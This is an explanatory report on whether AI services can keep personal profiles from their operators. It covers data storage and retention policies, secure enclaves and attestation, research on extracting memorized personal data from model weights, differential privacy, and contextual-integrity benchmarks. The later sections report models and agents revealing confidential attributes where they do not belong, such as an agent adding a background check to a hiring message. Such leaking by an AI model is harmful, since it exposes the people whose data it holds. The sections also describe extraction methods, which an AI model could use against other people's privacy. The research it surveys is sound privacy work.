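# Verifying claims that an AI holding personal profiles cannot disclose them to its operators

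## What the promise says and where a profile is kept

People tell AI chat services things that they tell few others. OpenAI said in January 2026 that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). These services build up personal profiles. A profile is information about an identifiable person that the person stated, the service collected or the model inferred. The operator is the company or body that runs the service, along with its staff, contractors and anyone who controls its machines.

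Some operators now promise that they will not have access to the profiles their services hold. In September 2026 the Canadian company Cohere assured business customers that their data would be off-limits to Cohere, as Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. A custodial promise is a claim that a service holding someone's data will keep it from a named party. This version is hard to judge because the party to be kept out also writes the software, owns or rents the machines and sets the rules. Customers can learn almost nothing about whether the promise is true by using the service.

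### One health detail and its copies

Joan is an invented ChatGPT user who lives in the United States and has epilepsy. Her employer does not know about it. She asks ChatGPT whether she can drive to work while her doctor is changing the dose of her medicine. She has also linked her hospital records to ChatGPT through its Health feature. OpenAI's published storage rules, as they stood in early December 2026, are detailed enough to establish fairly exactly where her epilepsy may be on record.

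A server first holds Joan's message in its working memory. The message crosses the internet encrypted, but the server decrypts it because a language model calculates with the text itself. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says the computation needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the model's weights (the numbers that training has set). Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data without decrypting it, but the paper judged it too immature for models of this size. The service may also add Joan's saved memories and parts of her hospital record to the text it sends to the model. On an ordinary server the operator controls the machine, the operating system and the program that assembles this text, so an administrator with enough rights could copy it as it passes. Some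 data can remain after the model answers. OpenAI's *Your data* says that when developers use its models through a programming interface (the API), the company may keep encrypted intermediate results computed from a prompt on the machines that ran it for up to 24 hours.

The conversation then stays in Joan's chat history until she deletes it. Under its published rules for consumer services, OpenAI removes a deleted chat within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat or must keep it for security or legal reasons. OpenAI may also keep a copy of a "temporary" chat, which never appears in the history, for up to 30 days. OpenAI encrypts stored chats, which protects Joan if someone steals a disk, but OpenAI can still decrypt them.

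If Joan has the memory feature on, the service may also save her condition as a separate item for use in later chats. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting the chat does not necessarily delete the memory, and deleting the memory does not delete the chat. The company may keep logs of deleted memories for another 30 days. Even with memory turned off, it may use some of this context for safety and security when it sees a rare and serious risk. OpenAI also holds a copy of her hospital records. Its *Health in ChatGPT* states that these are deleted within 30 days of Joan disconnecting the account, but anything that has already entered her conversations remains until she deletes those too.

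Joan has much less say over the remaining places:

- Logs. For API customers, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and longer where the law requires it or where it judges this reasonably necessary to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts and responses along with the verdicts of automated classifiers. The operator decides what goes into them.
- Backups. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, a survey of privacy risks in language models, found that Google took up to two months to carry out a deletion and held encrypted backups for up to six. The operator sets that schedule, and the user does not see the copies.
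- Human-review queues. The operator chooses which chats go to a reviewer and who the reviewer is. At Google, in the same survey, a chat that a reviewer had seen stayed on file for three years even if the user deleted it.
- The weights. Unless a consumer opts out, OpenAI may train on her chats, and an opt-out covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The company reduces the amount of personal information in the training data first. Some of what is left may still end up in the weights in recoverable form, which researchers call memorization. The operator decides whether to train, what to filter and who may run the resulting model. Joan has no delete button for this copy.

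A promise about "your data" could refer to data kept in any of at least eight places, and a promise that holds for one of them may not cover the others.

### Three claims that sound alike

Operators word their custodial promises similarly, but the promises rest on quite different things. The most common amounts to "we will not look". OpenAI's version lets a limited number of authorized staff and outside service providers open user content, but only to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support or fix faults, handle legal matters, or improve models where the user has not opted out. The company restricts access to those who need it, and it monitors and logs every access. These safeguards probably stop most idle curiosity, but they are an access policy, meaning a rule about who may see data, which the operator enforces through permissions, contracts or instructions and can change.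 OpenAI seems to recognize this limit, since the page describing these rules also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used".

Operators do change such rules. Mireshghallah and Li recorded that in September 2025 Anthropic went from keeping consumer chats for 30 days to keeping them for five years unless the user opted out of training. OpenAI changed the rules for its health feature, which it launched in January 2026 as a separate space with its own memories, stating that it did not train its foundation models on conversations there. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* of 19 November 2026, conversations that use connected health accounts can create memories for future chats, and can be used for training, depending on the user's settings. OpenAI still does not train on the synced records themselves, and it still keeps memories separate for chats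 from the earlier version. The company redesigned a product and published the new terms, so this doesn't look like a broken promise. But someone who chose the service in January for its separate space was relying on a rule that OpenAI was free to change.

"The model will not tell" is a claim about trained behaviour. A developer can train a model, and instruct it in writing, to decline requests for another person's private details. Suppose the model turns down every request for Joan's diagnosis, including those from OpenAI's own engineers. This only restricts people who ask the model, and an engineer with the right permissions can still open the database of chats or memories directly. Mireshghallah and Li make the same distinction in their classification of privacy incidents, where the entry for chats that leak through the provider reads "Model not directly involved". The operator can also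 replace the instructions that tell the model to refuse, or retrain the weights until the refusals stop. A thousand refusals in a test are therefore evidence about one set of weights under one set of instructions, not about who can read the stored chats and memories.

In ChatGPT, for example, Joan can mark a remembered fact, such as her epilepsy, "Don't mention this again". The model will then bring it up less often, but the chat in which she disclosed it remains stored.

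"We are unable to look" is a claim about a technical limit, and its familiar model is end-to-end encryption in messaging. Only the phones at either end hold the keys, which helps to give a mathematical guarantee that the company carrying the messages cannot read them, as Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) explain in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. A chatbot too large to run on a phone breaks this arrangement, because one of the "ends" is a server that has to read the message. The industry's answer is to run the model in a sealed part of the server. The law professors Christakis and Swire (2026) write in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that users of ordinary cloud computing must decide whom to trust not to read their data, whereas the claim here is that nobody can read it. Apple made a claim this strong for its Private Cloud Compute in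 2024. The developer Willison (2024) summarized the aim as a guarantee that data could not leak even to Apple engineers logged in to a machine to debug an outage.

While resisting a demand from the *New York Times* for user chats, OpenAI wrote that its long-term roadmap included encryption on the user's device, to make conversations "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". This plan implies that OpenAI could still read conversations at the time, whether or not it chose to.

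On the product page for its AI assistant, *Lumo*, Proton makes two kinds of claim. It states that it keeps no logs of what users ask and that only the user's device can decrypt saved conversations. The claim about saved conversations describes a technical limit, but the claim about logs describes how Proton behaves while its servers handle a question. Encrypting the saved copy afterwards doesn't prove that Proton kept no logs.

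A model can disclose private data to other users even if its operator cannot see that data. If an operator trained a model on private messages inside a perfectly sealed machine, other users could still extract some of them by questioning the model. *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages*, from Tech Policy Press, raises this danger for encrypted messaging. The reverse is also possible, since a service could prevent disclosure to other users while still letting its operators read the data.

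### Enclave, attestation, measurement, log

Four pieces of machinery turn up in nearly every serious attempt at "we are unable to look".

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware shields from the machine's own administrator. The processor encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it only for computation, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes. It also disables the debugging tools that would otherwise let someone watch the program run. According to Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, this separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the person whose data is inside.

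In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement identifying the software an enclave is running. A user's device can check the signature and refuse to send anything if the software is not the expected one. Anyone who extracted the signing key from the chip could forge the statement, so the check is reliable only if that key stays secret.

The measurement is the part of the attestation that identifies the software. It is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short value computed from the program and its settings that changes if either is altered. Anything left out of the calculation can change unnoticed. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits concluded from one audit that every unmeasured input can become a vulnerability.

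A transparency log is an append-only record, open to the public or to users, in which anyone can detect later alterations. The operator enters the measurement of each software release, and users' devices won't connect to an enclave whose measurement is missing. This is one answer to Willison's question about Apple's design: "How do you ensure that privacy isn't broken by a future code change?" With the log, the operator can still ship a bad release but can't keep it secret.

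A matching measurement identifies a program but does not show what the program does. To establish that, someone has to read the source code and confirm that the running program was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if one interested party controls the build, the others cannot be sure that party has not added a way to leak the data. They prefer a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source separately and compare the results.

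An enclave also protects Joan's prompt only while the model is processing it. Whether information about her epilepsy then reaches a log, a memory store or a training set depends on what the program inside the enclave sends out, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want data owners to be able to audit the program to confirm that it does not save, copy or log their data. Stored memories need separate protection. *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026) presents a design from TikTok that adds private storage encrypted with a key the user controls.

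### Five questions to put to every case

1. Which data does the promise cover? OpenAI's current health terms treat synced records and conversations differently. Joan's hospital file stays out of training whatever her settings. The sentence in which she typed out her condition may not, although it contains the same fact.

2. Which recipients does it exclude? "The company" is rarely the only party with access. OpenAI's health notice allows disclosure to vendors for hosting, customer service and safety monitoring, and to others if OpenAI determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has violated its terms or the law. Cohere's promise names both Cohere and the cloud providers.

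3. What enforces the limit? It may be a permission setting, a contract, a trained refusal, an encryption key or a chip. An OpenAI engineer, Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, argues that technical mechanisms such as enclaves and attestation give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. The law is a weaker backstop than many users may suppose. The US health privacy statute, HIPAA, binds certain parties such as care providers and insurers, so for health data typed into a chatbot it is largely "up to each company to set the rules", as a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology told the reporters of Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026).

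4. Who can change it, and would the user find out? Some of OpenAI's business customers have an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of the abuse-monitoring logs. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice in advance. Under one of the replacement arrangements, staff may read content that classifiers have flagged. An enclave does not remove this question, because operators update the software inside enclaves too.

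5. What can an outsider check? OpenAI logs staff access to chats, but those logs are its own. Probing the model from outside does not settle the matter either: Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called the privacy of cloud models an unsolved research problem for an auditor who has access only to the model. Published source code helps, though it takes an attestation to tie that code to the machine that answers the user. Cohere plans to open the full software stack that serves its models, so that independent auditors can test whether it logs, exports or leaks what customers send.

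## Experiments that recovered personal data from trained models

Suppose a company trains a model on chats in which Joan mentions her epilepsy, then deletes every stored copy of them. The model's weights may still contain that information. The company's engineers can run the model as often as they like, without the instructions and filters that customers face, and can compute the exact probability it assigns to any sentence. A promise that the model will not disclose her condition to its operator has to hold even when the engineers have this access.

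Researchers have mostly studied the problem through extraction, which means recovering training text that a model has memorized in its weights. A model can also leak text from its prompt or from a memory store, but detecting those leaks requires different tests.

### Why models memorize

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in each training text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues pointed out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) that a model gets the best possible score on any one text by reciting it. Many people nevertheless assumed that large models would memorize very little, because these models went through their huge training collections only a few times and predicted new text almost as well as the text they were trained on. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Carlini and colleagues examined, had an average error only about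 10% lower on its training data than on unseen text.

Researchers generated a large number of texts with GPT-2, selected 1,800 to which the model assigned suspiciously high probability, and asked the model's creators to check them against the training data. The check confirmed that 604 were memorized. Of these, 46 contained individuals' names in text other than news, and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private people. One output gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Another gave the usernames of six people in a chat-room conversation that appeared in a single training document.

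The team thought GPT-2 had memorized far more of its training data than the 604 hits from their search. The data were already public, but Carlini and colleagues saw the harm as a breach of contextual integrity. Under that theory, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which the information was shared. Someone had posted the contact details for a software project, and the model repeated them outside that project. Some of the memorized text had since disappeared from the web pages it came from, but a copy remained in the weights.

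Three things make memorization more likely or easier to expose:

- Repetition. One GPT-2 training document listed the same web links over and over. The largest version of the model reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, and none of those that occurred 17 times or fewer.
- Model size. The smallest GPT-2 reproduced none of these links without extra help. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which share their training data, on 10,000 passages from the Enron company's emails. The model with 1 billion parameters (individual weights) completed 0.76% of them word for word, the one with 2.8 billion 1.3%, and the one with 12 billion 3.07%.
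- Length of context. Given only the first digits of pi, GPT-2 continued correctly for 25 digits. With two more words naming the number, it managed 799. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, found the same pattern in three newer chat-tuned models, using 50,000 web passages: the more of a passage the model received, the more probable the true continuation became.

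The effect of context gives the operator an advantage over a stranger. A company that kept part of Joan's conversation in a log can prompt the model with the start of her message, which a stranger who wants her diagnosis would have to guess.

Satvaty and colleagues also placed other documents before each passage, as services do when they look things up before answering. This lowered the number of extractable passages overall, but a core set remained extractable whatever text came first, and a few passages became extractable only with the added text. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models which fill in masked words over several steps still leaked some personal information, but substantially less than comparable models that write from left to right.

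### What counts as an extraction

Carlini and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if GPT-2 produced it and the training data contained it. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that a match alone is not enough to show memorization, because a good model can also complete sufficiently predictable sentences it has never seen. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training set, and 5,000 more from entries dated after its training ended. They then gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and tested whether it could continue the passage exactly.

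The model got the next 10 tokens right for 7.54% of the training passages. It also did so for 1.84% of later passages, which it could not have memorized, so about 24% of the apparent extractions could have been ordinary prediction. For 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single match, on text that the model had probably seen after all.

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) warns about another paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that retrained commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. That figure counted matches as short as five words, while the usual minimum in the field, according to Cooper, is 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. It also pooled matches over 100 outputs for every excerpt, and the prompts contained plot summaries that may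 have given away some of the wording. Cooper considers the 85–90% measure invalid, but accepts that the longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, were real extractions. Cooper objected in public because people preparing copyright lawsuits had been asking about the paper.

Cooper and colleagues argue that other researchers make the opposite mistake of dismissing extraction as evidence altogether, because models sometimes reproduce word for word text that was not in their training data. Researchers can answer this objection with a comparison on unseen text, which measures how often this happens.

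The 50-token standard suits personal data badly because a personal fact can be much shorter. "Joan has epilepsy" takes only a handful of tokens, so a test that counts only 50-token matches would miss it even if the model had memorized it. But seeing the sentence in the model's output would not prove that the model had learned it from her chats, since epilepsy is common and the model could have guessed. A phone number is easier to judge because a chance match is so unlikely. For short facts, the comparison with unseen text seems more useful than any fixed length. Asking the same question about people who were never in the data shows how often the model guesses right.

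A model can also memorize text that cannot be extracted in practice. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave to passages of *The Da Vinci Code* with those it gave to a book by the same author published after the model was trained. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of the novel would be likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The rest of the memorized text was too improbable to sample, although traces of it were still detectable in the weights. Failing to extract a text therefore does not show that it was absent from the training data.

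These experiments do not mean that a model stores documents as files. Hayes and colleagues, most of them at Google, stress that models do not contain exact copies and that "memorized" means only that someone can get the model to generate a very close copy. European law has its own test for whether such a model counts as anonymous.

### How often it happens, and whether one mention is enough

In most extraction experiments, researchers try hard to make a model reproduce its training text. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how often models do this when nobody is trying to extract the text. They needed models whose complete training data they could search, which ruled out commercial models and most models with downloadable weights. They used three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and counted the outputs that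 shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training data.

| What the model received | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Unseen sentences close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

Most of the long matches from empty prompts were software licences, code and templates that occur many times in the training data, which makes the high figure less alarming. But when Barmina and colleagues counted only matches that occur once in the whole training set, one of the models still produced them in 6.6% of its unprompted outputs. The team tested models before any chat training and warns against applying the rates to finished assistants.

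For Joan, the more relevant case is someone who wants a particular text. When Barmina and colleagues gave the models the opening of a random training document, only 1.0–2.2% of outputs contained the true continuation, mostly for documents with duplicates. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine tested 1,000 passages that each occur only once in the training data of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, and recovered about half of the continuations exactly. Their passages came from a benchmark built for an extraction contest, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to the risk for an arbitrary text. But their result shows that a text can be recovered even if it appears in the training data only once.

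Later training can also affect whether a model exposes personal data it saw only once. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, inserted email addresses into a training set once each and tested the model at regular intervals during training. Some addresses could not be extracted soon after the model saw them but could be extracted later. In some settings, these made up as much as a third of all the memorization found. The trigger was usually later text that shared a name with the address. When the researchers removed the overlapping text for 177 such addresses and repeated that stage of training, all but 10 could no longer be extracted. Adding more people's details to the training data also increased extraction of details already there, by up to about 7.5 times.

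An audit of a model is no longer valid once the operator trains the model further. For example, every test in January might fail to recover the chats of a user named Joan, but her chats might become recoverable in March, after the operator has trained the model on chats from other people named Joan.

### What one clean test is worth

Extraction tests have traditionally prompted the model once and had it always pick the most probable next token. Hayes and colleagues show that this can miss memorized text. In one example, the model matched 36 tokens of a passage, then diverged because it ranked the correct next token second. With the random sampling that many real services use, the same model would have reproduced the whole passage about one time in six.

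They propose to measure the number of attempts instead. Let q be the probability that one sample reproduces the text, and p the chance of success that the tester wants. All n independent samples miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the number needed is

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

If q, the chance that one sample contains the text, is 0.001, a tester needs log(0.1) / log(0.999), or about 2,300, samples for a 90% chance of seeing the text at least once. A tester who draws only 100 samples will miss it about 90% of the time, though it would appear about a thousand times in a million samples. If 2,300 samples don't contain the text, that is evidence only about that text, that prompt and that version of the model.

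By the traditional test, 1.3% of passages from the Enron emails were extractable from the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. With unlimited attempts, the figure rose to 9.04%. Because so many attempts could produce matches by luck, Hayes and colleagues also tested emails that the model had never seen. When they required a 90% chance of success within 500,000 attempts, 4.4% of the training emails and 0.3% of the unseen ones qualified.

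The measure can also make a model look safer, because someone allowed only a few attempts will often recover less than the traditional test suggests. Hayes and colleagues note that a service could enforce such a limit. That would help against customers, but the operator sets the limit and doesn't have to sample at all. Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate q for a given text in a single pass, which is how Hayes and colleagues obtained most of their results. An engineer could check whether the model had memorized a particular sentence about Joan by comparing that sentence's probability with those of similar sentences about invented people.

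### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts it suspiciously well. Its reliability is disputed, but it seems to suit Joan's needs because she could test her own messages without extracting anything.

Al Sahili and colleagues recount the dispute over membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. Duan and colleagues tried existing methods on training and test texts from the same collection, and found that many performed close to random guessing. Critics replied that this set-up deliberately removed the differences that such methods rely on. Meeus and colleagues then showed that in widely used benchmarks, the texts inside and outside the training data differed so much, for example in date,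 that a simple word-counting program could tell them apart almost perfectly without consulting the model. Some reported successes may therefore have come from detecting a text's age rather than its presence in the training data. Later work found that strong methods can succeed on some records, but that a record's vulnerability to membership inference does not predict whether anyone can extract it.

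Al Sahili and colleagues generated 20 candidate continuations for each passage and used a range of membership methods to pick the genuine one. The best methods were only marginally better than choosing the continuation that the model rated most probable.

A test of this kind can wrongly flag Joan's message as training data because it resembles other training text, or miss the message when it was in the data. The comparison that Cooper and colleagues propose limits false alarms by fixing their rate in advance. It does not address misses, so a text that falls below the threshold supports no conclusion about whether it was in the data.

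### Filters and refusals leave the weights as they are

Carlini and colleagues recommend removing personal data and duplicates before training, but only as a first line of defence.

Most protections added after training act on the model's output. Chat training makes a model much less likely to recite memorized text under standard extraction tests, as Cooper explains, but the text stays in the weights, and further training on other data can make the model recite it again. Researchers have also extracted memorized text from commercial models despite their safeguards, as Luo and colleagues summarize.

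An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's answer before the user sees it. It can help stop other customers from extracting personal data but, like a trained refusal, it does not stop the operator, who can run the same weights without it. The filter also needs a way to recognize memorized text. Carlini and colleagues suggested using membership inference for this, but its errors would then become the filter's errors.

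Removing Joan's chats from the data and retraining from scratch does change the weights. This is the most dependable form of deletion currently available, but it is expensive. Borkar and colleagues also found that after they removed some people's details and retrained, the model memorized other people's details that had not been extractable before, so fully honouring Joan's request could expose someone else.

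### A mathematical limit, and what it costs

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a computation outputs. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record, and a randomized training procedure M. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that the two training sets lead to nearly the same distribution of models. The second number, δ, is a small allowance added to that limit. In practice, developers cap each training example's influence on each update of the weights and then add random noise. The limit applies to the finished weights, so, unlike filters and refusals, it holds against the operator's engineers as much as against customers. The limit does not cover the training data, which the operator must hold to train the model.

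Google's VaultGemma is the main large-scale test of training with differential privacy. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe training a 1-billion-parameter model this way from the start, on the same mixture of data as the earlier Gemma 2 models. They consider this much safer than adding privacy only in a later stage of training, which does not erase what a model has already memorized. Their guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a model trained without Joan's sequence had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a statement about her, training on that sequence could raise the chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, since e² is about 7.4.

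The team then tried to extract about a million training samples and detected no memorization. Every comparable Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. Finding none would be weak evidence by itself, but this result is consistent with a proof.

VaultGemma is less capable as a result. It scored 11.24 on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, while the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 39.75. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, it scored 39.09 against 61.04. Its developers estimate that it is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

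VaultGemma also makes more false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims in them. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 50.3% for a Gemma 2 model trained on the same data. Private training doesn't account for all of either gap, because Gemma 3 is newer and the Gemma 2 model is twice as large. But VaultGemma did no better on these topics than GPT-2, which dates from before the articles existed. The errors probably arise because the noise added in private training spreads probability over more words, including wrong ones. A private model that has not learned a fact may state something false instead of leaving it out.

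Ramesh and colleagues also measured how often a fact must occur in the training data before a differentially private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model recalled facts that occurred once per pass. With enough noise to keep ε at 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that occurred 60 times per pass (900 times in all).

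Differential privacy creates a problem for any service that wants to keep profiles in a model's weights. It can stop the model from revealing that Joan has epilepsy only by stopping it from learning that fact, so the model can't use the fact to help her either. A service that needs to know her history has to store it somewhere else, such as a memory database, which private training doesn't protect.

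### One person, many sequences

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence, and a sequence is not a person. At Cooper's ratio of 37 words to 50 tokens, 1,024 tokens come to about 760 words. If Joan's information occurs in k sequences, the published guarantee implies a weaker one for all of them together. The factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), and δ grows to δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1). With VaultGemma's numbers:

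| Sequences containing Joan's data | Factor | Extra allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.00000000011 |
| 2 | 55 | 0.0000000009 |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 485 million | 0.008 |
| 13 | 196 billion | more than 1 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so at 13 sequences, or roughly 10,000 words, the guarantee no longer limits anything. For the one-in-a-million statement, this already happens by seven sequences. Even a single web page can reach seven, because Sinha and colleagues sampled some documents up to seven times and their guarantee counts each repeat separately. Someone who chats with an assistant every day could pass 13 sequences within weeks.

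These are worst-case ceilings. A calculation from the details of the training run might give tighter ones, and the failure to detect any memorization suggests that actual leakage is far lower. But the advantage of differential privacy over testing was that it provides a ceiling, and the published ceiling is too high to be useful for a person with many records.

The remedy is to apply the limit to each person, so that it covers everything Joan contributed. Carlini and colleagues noted that this requires knowing who wrote each document, which nobody knows for text collected from the open web. A chat service does know, because its users have accounts. It could treat all of Joan's chats as one record, though this would probably reduce the model's quality further, since the training would have to hide a much larger contribution. Joan's record would not include her brother's chats, even those in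 which he asks what to do if his sister has a seizure.

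## Tests of whether models keep a profile within its proper setting

If Joan asks an assistant with a memory feature to write to her landlord, the prompt may include both her address and the fact that she has epilepsy, and no permission setting separates the two. The service relies on the model to use the address and leave out the epilepsy. Since 2023, researchers have been measuring how often models do this.

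### Contextual integrity and its five parameters

To count leaks, researchers need a rule for which facts belong in which message. Most take it from contextual integrity, a theory by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech. The theory defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of a social context, such as health care or education, rather than as secrecy. Nissenbaum (2019) explains in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that the description of a norm is ambiguous unless it specifies five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the information is shared.

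Suppose Joan has her assistant send her seizure diary to her neurologist, and compare that with the same diary going to the company that runs the assistant:

| Parameter | Flow to her doctor | Flow to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Joan, through her assistant | Joan, through her assistant |
| Recipient | Her neurologist | An engineer at the company |
| Subject | Joan | Joan |
| Type of information | Dates of seizures, doses of medicine | Dates of seizures, doses of medicine |
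| Condition of transfer | In confidence, for her treatment | In confidence, for her treatment |

The diary is equally sensitive in both columns. Its flow to the neurologist fits the norms of health care. Its flow to the engineer breaks those norms, even if the engineer never tells anyone, because the engineer has no part in Joan's treatment.

For Nissenbaum this is only a presumption against the flow. One then weighs the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context itself. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of health care. But Nissenbaum accepts that doctors may sometimes have to report a disease to public health officials against the patient's wishes. An operator could try to argue similarly that staff should be allowed to open a chat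 to repair a fault. Pointing to a consent box would not settle the matter, because under this theory a flow can be wrong even if the company followed a procedure.

The five parameters omit what the recipient does with the information, which matters a good deal for AI services. OpenAI is the same recipient whether it uses Joan's message to answer her or to train a model. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged adding use as a sixth parameter, and Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can obtain data by buying the firm that holds it.

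### Knowing a norm and following it

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) turns the theory into a test called ConfAIde, which has four levels of increasing difficulty. At the first level, the model rates how sensitive a type of information is. At the second, it judges whether particular flows of information would meet people's expectations. The third has 270 short stories in which one character confides a secret to another, who later has some reason to pass it on, and the model writes what the confidant should say. At the fourth, colleagues in a meeting discuss someone's secret before that person joins, and the model writes a summary for everyone who attended.

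GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, agreed closely with people about which information is sensitive (a correlation of 0.86) but hardly at all about the stories (0.10). It leaked the secret in 39% of its meeting summaries, and for 80% of the meetings it leaked the secret at least once in ten attempts. The gap between knowledge and conduct was clearest in ChatGPT, which answered wrongly only 4% of the time when asked directly whether sharing the secret was acceptable, but gave the secret away at least once in ten attempts in 93% of the stories. The prompts had told both models to respect privacy. Instructing ChatGPT to reason step by step made its results slightly worse, and in about half of the failures that the team inspected, the model acknowledged the importance of privacy and then revealed the secret.

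*PrivacyLens* (2024) shifted testing from models' answers to their actions as agents that carry out tasks with tools such as email. It found that neither larger models nor better prompts solved the problem of sharing information outside its proper setting. It used only American privacy norms, and GPT-4 performed every task up to the last step, so the results for other models cover only the final action.

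### Leaks accumulate

Both tests gave a model a handful of facts at a time. A real profile is much larger, and each fact in it is appropriate for some recipients and not for others. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses profiles of ten invented people, with an average of 147 attributes each, covering health, money, legal trouble and relationships. Models received a whole profile and wrote messages for about 46 purposes per person, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. GPT-5 labelled which attributes each message needed and which it should omit, answering as people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. The researchers scored only the cases on which all three personas agreed, so the violations they counted are fairly clear.

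An attribute counted as violated if the model revealed it in any of five attempts at any task where it did not belong. By that measure, GPT-4o violated 14.8% of attributes, GPT-5 25.1%, Claude Sonnet 4 44.4% and Qwen-3 32B 69.1%. GPT-4o scored low partly because it said less, including only 44% of the facts its messages needed. One message to a human resources office included the case number of a divorce, and another to an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus. More often, models chose the right subject but gave too much detail about it.

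These models are now old, but how their leaks accumulated is still instructive. After one task, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the attributes somewhere they did not belong. After 40 tasks the figure was 9.6%, and five attempts at each task brought it to 25.1%, because the model leaked different attributes in response to identical prompts. As with repeated attempts at extraction, a small chance of a leak each time adds up for someone who relies on an assistant every day. The profile also grows, and violations rose steadily as the team added facts the task did not need. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found the same trend in office assistants and tool-using agents, and showed by shuffling the order of events that the amount of stored content drove it.

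Newer models do not appear to have solved this. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, gave 12 combinations of model and agent software 936 office tasks across applications such as Gmail, Slack and Calendar. In one of them, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate, and an agent running on GPT-6 Astra added a confidential background check to the message for the hiring manager. Each agent attempted every task five times. Some of the results:

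| Model and agent software | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All of these agents completed at least 95% of the tasks, so differences in competence do not explain why some leaked more than others. Leaking also depended on the software around the model. The share of tasks in which Claude Opus 5 leaked was 11 percentage points higher under OpenClaw than under Claude Code.

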